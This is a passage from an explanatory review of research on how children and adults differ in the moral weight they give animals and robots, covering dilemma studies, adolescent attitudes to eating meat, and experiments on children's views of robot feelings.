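Some of the results fit less well. American children and adults did not differ significantly when choosing between a less clever person and a clever monkey (p = .20), although the difference was in the expected direction and was significant in the larger Spanish study. The Spanish choices between one person and five monkeys are a more serious exception. Children leaned towards the monkeys only 0.11 to 0.24 more than adults did, and the difference was not significant. Spanish adults were close to evenly split between one clever person and five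 less clever monkeys (average −0.15), whereas most American adults in the 2021 study had saved one human over 100 dogs. The strength of adults' preference for saving a single human, and the difference between children and adults, may therefore depend on the country, the animal or the story.

### Do children treat any two options alike?

Another objection to these experiments is that children may treat both sides of any dilemma evenly, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how they value animals. The choices between two members of the same species help to test this.

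The American results are consistent with the objection. When choosing between a clever and a less clever person, children averaged exactly 0.00, while adults favoured the clever one (−0.50). The children averaged −0.19 when choosing between two monkeys, which was not significantly different from zero. But the spread of their answers about the two people implies that about 80% of the children chose one person over the other, with roughly equal numbers choosing each. They may have disagreed about who should be saved, or had no preference and picked at random.

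Spanish children favoured the clever person over the less clever one (−0.31) and the clever monkey over the less clever one (−0.34), and neither result differed significantly from that of Spanish adults. But the children favoured humans over monkeys less than the adults did. A general habit of treating both sides equally cannot explain this pattern.

Cao and colleagues found that even young children value some human lives above others, which also does not fit such a habit. In that study, younger children preferred people of their own sex more strongly than older children did. Young children can evidently favour their own group when deciding who should live, which makes it more striking that they favour humans so little over animals.

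Random answers from younger children could still have exaggerated the gap between American children and adults. Cao and colleagues found that computer models predicted older children's choices more accurately than younger children's, which suggests that younger children choose less systematically. Random answers pull a group's average towards zero, which would make children look more impartial than they are. The American children were younger on average than the Spanish ones (6.7 years against 8.5), and their answers about ordinary monkeys were close to zero. Random answering cannot explain why children's averages in both countries went past zero, in favour of the super smart monkey, while adults' averages did not.

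## Why concern for animals may narrow with age, and whether robots fit the pattern

The preference for humans over animals is weak at nine and strong in adults, so it presumably grows in between. The leading explanation is that people learn it from the norms and practices around them. Matti Wilks made this argument in *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023), a podcast interview with the Sentience Institute, which studies how moral concern widens. Group biases usually appear early. By about four, children favour their own group even when a researcher has only just assigned them to it, and this bias then levels off. Children also tend to start understanding at around four or five that other people can hold false beliefs. But at ten they still favour humans over animals only weakly. Wilks thinks an innate preference would be unlikely to emerge so late, when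 children have already had years to learn from other people.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, Wilks and colleagues also suggested that children may come to believe humans matter far more than animals only as they discover how people use animals. Young children in cities often get to know animals as characters with human traits, while adults shelter the children from meat production and animal experiments.

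The interviewer asked why children, who learn from their parents from birth, would take more than ten years to learn this. Wilks replied that social learning is probably only part of the explanation and that the research is at a very early stage. Young children learn blanket rules such as "share" and "help others", and six-year-olds will even throw away a spare item to keep a division equal. They learn only later that resources are limited, that helping means giving something up and that meat comes from animals. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a mixture of norms, knowledge and awareness of trade-offs could explain a change at almost any age.

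The late timing is weak evidence because biological changes can also come late, and the 2021 study compared different generations and included no adolescents. Stronger evidence would show when the change happens and whether it depends on how people live.

### Adolescence and eating meat

*How do children value animals?*, a 2022 research review by Neldner and Wilks, concludes that the moral standing children give animals falls from late childhood through adolescence and into adulthood. Much of the evidence about adolescence comes from studies of eating meat. In one British study, Luke McGuire and colleagues found that children aged 9 to 11 thought eating animals less acceptable than adults did, and were more likely to class farm animals as pets than as food. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Children less likely than adults to see farm animals as food* concludes that the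 adult view develops sometime between age 11 and adulthood.

A later study by McGuire's team, *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, also included adolescents. Its 289 participants in the United Kingdom rated how okay it is to eat animals and explained why. The "unsure" row combines "a bit okay" and "a bit not okay".

| | Children (9 to 11) | Adolescents (12 to 17) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
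| Okay | 39% | 70% | 56% |
| Unsure | 41% | 24% | 27% |
| Not okay | 20% | 7% | 18% |

Adolescents and adults were more likely than children to argue that eating meat is natural or necessary, or that farmers can kill animals humanely. Children relied more on arguments about animal welfare. All three age groups were about equally likely to say that meat tastes nice.

Adolescents also scored highest on a speciesism questionnaire, which included statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Children and adults did not differ significantly, which seems to contradict the 2021 study. But judging by the reported statistics, this analysis covered only 202 people. Since 189 of the participants were adolescents or adults, as few as 13 of the 100 children may have been included. The peak in adolescence is also uncertain, because 18 of the 113 adults were vegetarian or vegan,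 compared with two of the adolescents.

A German study, *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals from childhood* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 571 people aged 8 to 74, about a quarter of them vegetarian or vegan. Children had similar views whether or not they ate meat. With age, meat eaters became more speciesist and more accepting of eating meat, while the views of vegetarians and vegans changed little. The team estimated that acceptance of meat rises fastest at about 14 and speciesism at about 17.

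These ages are very rough. The estimate for meat could be from 9.5 to 24, which is almost the whole range the team searched. The estimate for speciesism (13.5 to 22.5) is a little more precise, but it falls close to the age where the method changed. Pupils up to 18 filled in a paper questionnaire at school, while adults answered a differently worded version online. The team also counted people as "more speciesist" if they scored at least 3 out of 7, so many of them may not have agreed with the statements.

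The difference between vegetarians and meat-eaters is more informative. If growing up were enough to make people speciesist, vegetarians should become more speciesist too. But people who keep valuing animals may be the ones who give up meat, and the team recruited some of its adults through vegetarian forums, where the most committed vegetarians are likely to gather. This selection could produce the same pattern even if diet had no effect on anyone's views.

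Bagus and colleagues favour an explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. Young children know little about how meat is produced and seldom choose their meals, so they can object to killing animals and still eat them without noticing a conflict. Adolescents know more and choose more for themselves. They can resolve the conflict by giving up meat or by persuading themselves, without being taught, that animals matter less. The team also considers a simpler possibility, that adolescents pick up their friends' attitudes. Following the same children for several years could show whether their views change after they learn about farming or after their friends' views change.

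Research by Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza fits the idea of dissonance. They told children and adults that an animal was either intelligent or not. Some of the animals were ones people usually eat, such as chickens, and others were not, such as kakapos. According to Marshall and colleagues, adults were more likely than children to ignore this information when the animal was one people eat. Adults who want to keep eating chicken have a reason to ignore it, but children may not yet feel the need.

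Norms can also affect children's judgments directly. The University of Exeter's *How cultural traditions like Christmas makes eating meat more acceptable to children* describes *Values Over Virtues*, a December 2025 paper by Alexander Carter, Nadira Faber and Luke McGuire. When the researchers emphasised the cultural importance of an occasion such as Christmas dinner, children became more accepting of eating meat and appealed more to tradition and less to animal welfare. This supports social learning more directly than comparisons between ages do. But accepting meat at Christmas dinner is very different from believing that one human life is worth more than a hundred dogs.

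### Does concern narrow in general?

Marshall and her co-authors, who include Wilks and Caviola, argue that the change in how people value animals is part of a wider pattern. They review children's judgments about strangers compared with family and friends, people far away compared with people nearby, and animals compared with humans. They conclude that younger children extend concern more widely than older children and adults do in all three areas.

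One study asked children aged 5 to 10 in five countries whether a nearby parent, friend or stranger had to help a child who had fallen over or was hungry. In every country, the younger children thought all three had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only parents did. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought all three did, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger ones to think that friends and strangers had to help.

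In Uganda, concern widens with age rather than narrowing. This supports the case for social learning, because growing up cannot by itself explain why concern narrows in other countries. However, this study was about duties to other children, and nobody has shown that the same cultures differ in how children come to value animals.

The evidence about physical distance is harder to interpret. Marshall and Wilks asked American children aged 5 to 9 and adults whether a bystander had to help someone near or far away. Younger children were more likely to say yes at either distance, and distance made less difference to their answers. But Wilks said in the interview that older children and adults rarely thought anyone had to help, and older children often explained that people can choose what they do. They may have cared about distant strangers as much as ever, but no longer thought of helping as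 a duty.

Marshall and colleagues offer three possible explanations for narrowing:

- **Social learning:** adults first teach children simple messages about helping everyone, and children later pick up narrower norms, including speciesism.
- **Costs:** young children may not yet grasp that helping one individual can mean not helping another.
- **Concepts:** their understanding of ideas such as kinship and distance may still be developing.

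Trade-offs explain little about the choices in the sinking-boat story, which made it plain that saving one group meant losing the other. A poor understanding of animals is also unlikely to be the reason, since American children rated the minds of dogs and pigs much as adults did. Of the three explanations, social learning fits the animal studies best, but mostly because the other two fit badly.

Marshall and colleagues accept that concern widens with age in other areas. Older children share more with strangers, and they are more willing to correct inequalities between children of different races and to give other groups an equal share. Some studies of whom children actually help and share with find that concern widens with age, while others find that it narrows. Marshall and colleagues also limit their claim to judgments about helping and protecting. They mention that women and children had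 priority in the Titanic's lifeboats when American women did not have the vote. Similarly, a child who would save a dog before a person may not think of the dog as the person's equal in other respects.

### What children and adults think of a robot

Sommer and colleagues asked children about robots in 2019 but did not compare their answers with those of adults. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) made that comparison in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*. In their first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 saw cartoon pictures of a boy named Matt pushing Drew to the ground and calling him a mean name. Some children heard that Drew was a boy, others that he was a robot or a toy bear. They said how much each act had hurt Drew and how much trouble Matt should get into.

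The children also rated Drew's mind. Four questions were about thinking and self-control, such as whether Drew could plan or remember, and four were about feelings (anger, fear, hunger and happiness). In the second experiment, 156 American adults answered the same questions online. The averages below are on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
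| Thinking, adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Feelings, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Feelings, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much it hurt, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much it hurt, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children and adults disagreed most about feelings. Children thought that a robot feels less than a boy but still feels a good deal, while adults thought it feels almost as little as a toy bear. Children wanted similar punishment for hurting a boy and hurting a robot. Adults wanted less punishment when the victim was a robot, though the difference was small (0.37 points). They may have thought that pushing a robot over is bad behavior even if the robot feels nothing.

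In the third experiment, the researchers looked for the age at which views change. A child can believe that a robot suffers without caring about it, so they replaced the question about hurt with a more clearly moral one, whether it was okay for Matt to do what he did. All 148 children, aged 5 to 10, judged the mistreatment of the boy, the robot and the bear. Compared with mistreating the boy, they thought on average that mistreating the robot was slightly more acceptable and mistreating the bear much more acceptable.

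Older children credited the robot with fewer feelings and were more tolerant of mistreating it, but their beliefs changed faster than their moral judgments. The gap between the boy and the robot grew by about 0.34 points a year for feelings, but by only about 0.10 points a year for how wrong the mistreatment was. Children who thought a character had fewer feelings also tended to find mistreating it more acceptable. Beliefs about a character's thinking and self-control predicted these judgments less well.

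Children's preference for humans over dogs and pigs barely changed between ages 5 and 9, whereas their views of robots were already becoming more like those of adults. This shift in views of robots may continue into adolescence. Reinecke and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which children watched an experimenter treat a robot badly. Fifteen-year-olds were less likely than 9- and 12-year-olds to see the robot as having a mind and deserving moral concern.

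### Did the children mean it?

In the fourth experiment, each of 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens, which they could either give away or keep and exchange for a prize. They played separately with a human, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. The researchers had predicted that children would give most to the human, then to the robot, and least to the bear and the rock. But the only significant differences were that the human and the robot each received more than the rock.

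Children did not give significantly less to the robot or the toy bear than to the human, so the robot result may not mean that they value robots as much as humans. With age, they gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock relative to the human. The decline for the robot was about 0.12 tokens a year and barely significant.

The researchers hoped the game would show whether children were only pretending when they said that a robot has feelings, since a child who was pretending should not give away real tokens. But some children gave tokens to the rock, perhaps to look generous in front of the experimenter. Children who thought a character had more of a mind did tend to give it more, so their answers were not meaningless. Still, the game cannot show how many of them sincerely believed that a robot could benefit from a token.

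It is not certain why children thought it wrong to push the robot. They may have been concerned for the robot itself or thought it wrong to damage something useful or valuable. The pictures showed a humanoid robot, and the researchers did not test chatbots, which can talk but have no body. All the participants came from the United States and Canada, and adults took part only in the second experiment.

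Even preschoolers do not treat robots like people in every way. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, 58 Italian children aged 3 to 5 watched videos of a person and a robot looking at things. The children worked out what the person liked from where the person looked, but did not do the same with the robot.

None of the four experiments by Reinecke and colleagues made participants choose between a robot and a human, as the boat dilemmas did with humans and animals. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, came closer. They showed 5- and 6-year-olds in Changsha, China, a vehicle heading for one or more characters. The children could press a switch to send it towards others instead. But the characters in each dilemma were either all humans or all robots, so the children never chose between the two.

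Some characters had behaved well beforehand and others badly. In the first study, with 36 children, bad behaviour meant breaking everyday rules, for example by jumping a queue. In the second, with 38 other children, it meant physically hurting people. After each choice, children rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 7.

The characters' behavior mattered far more to children than whether the characters were human. Children nearly always saved the well-behaved ones, including robots. In the second study, they thought it slightly more appropriate to save badly behaved humans than badly behaved robots. When the characters on both roads had behaved badly, the average rating was 2.78 for humans and 2.28 for robots. Children also seemed more willing to press the switch for humans, but this result disappeared when the researchers used a different statistical model.

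These results suggest that 5- and 6-year-olds give humans some extra moral weight, at least when the character has done nothing to deserve help. But Zeng and colleagues tested no adults, so they cannot show whether the preference grows with age. *Preschoolers Prioritize Humans Over Robots Less Than Adults Do*, a 2024 eye-tracking study by Zhou and colleagues that they cite, addresses this question more directly.

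### Why robots are a different case

Children are more generous than adults to both robots and animals, but the reasons appear to differ. American children and adults had similar beliefs about the minds of dogs and pigs, and still chose differently. With robots, the beliefs themselves change with age. A ten-year-old who no longer minds someone pushing a robot over may have concluded that it feels nothing, rather than learned to care less about beings that do feel.

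This interpretation assumes that beliefs about feelings drive moral concern. The experiments found only a correlation between the two, and a child who already cares about a robot may be more likely to believe it can be hurt. People may also care less about robots just because of what they are made of, which some researchers call substratism, by analogy with speciesism. To test this, researchers could tell participants that a robot and a human think and feel exactly alike, much as Caviola and colleagues did with clever people and monkeys.

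Wilks expects people to extend moral concern less readily to artificial minds than to animals. An intelligent dog is made of the same stuff as we are, but a machine may seem unnatural, which could make people doubt that it can feel at all. Wilks also noted, however, that people seem to worry about unnaturalness mostly in things that enter the body, such as food and medicine, so they may object less to a machine that stays outside it. There is little evidence on this yet.

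Wilks also thinks that positive contact could do a lot to improve attitudes to artificial minds, as it seems to with animals. But robots may seem threatening in a way that pets do not. Wilks mentioned a study in which exposure to AI at work increased people's prejudice, and suggested that the effect depends on where people draw the line between their own group and others. They may draw it between themselves and other people, and feel more threatened, or they may draw it between all people and the machines.
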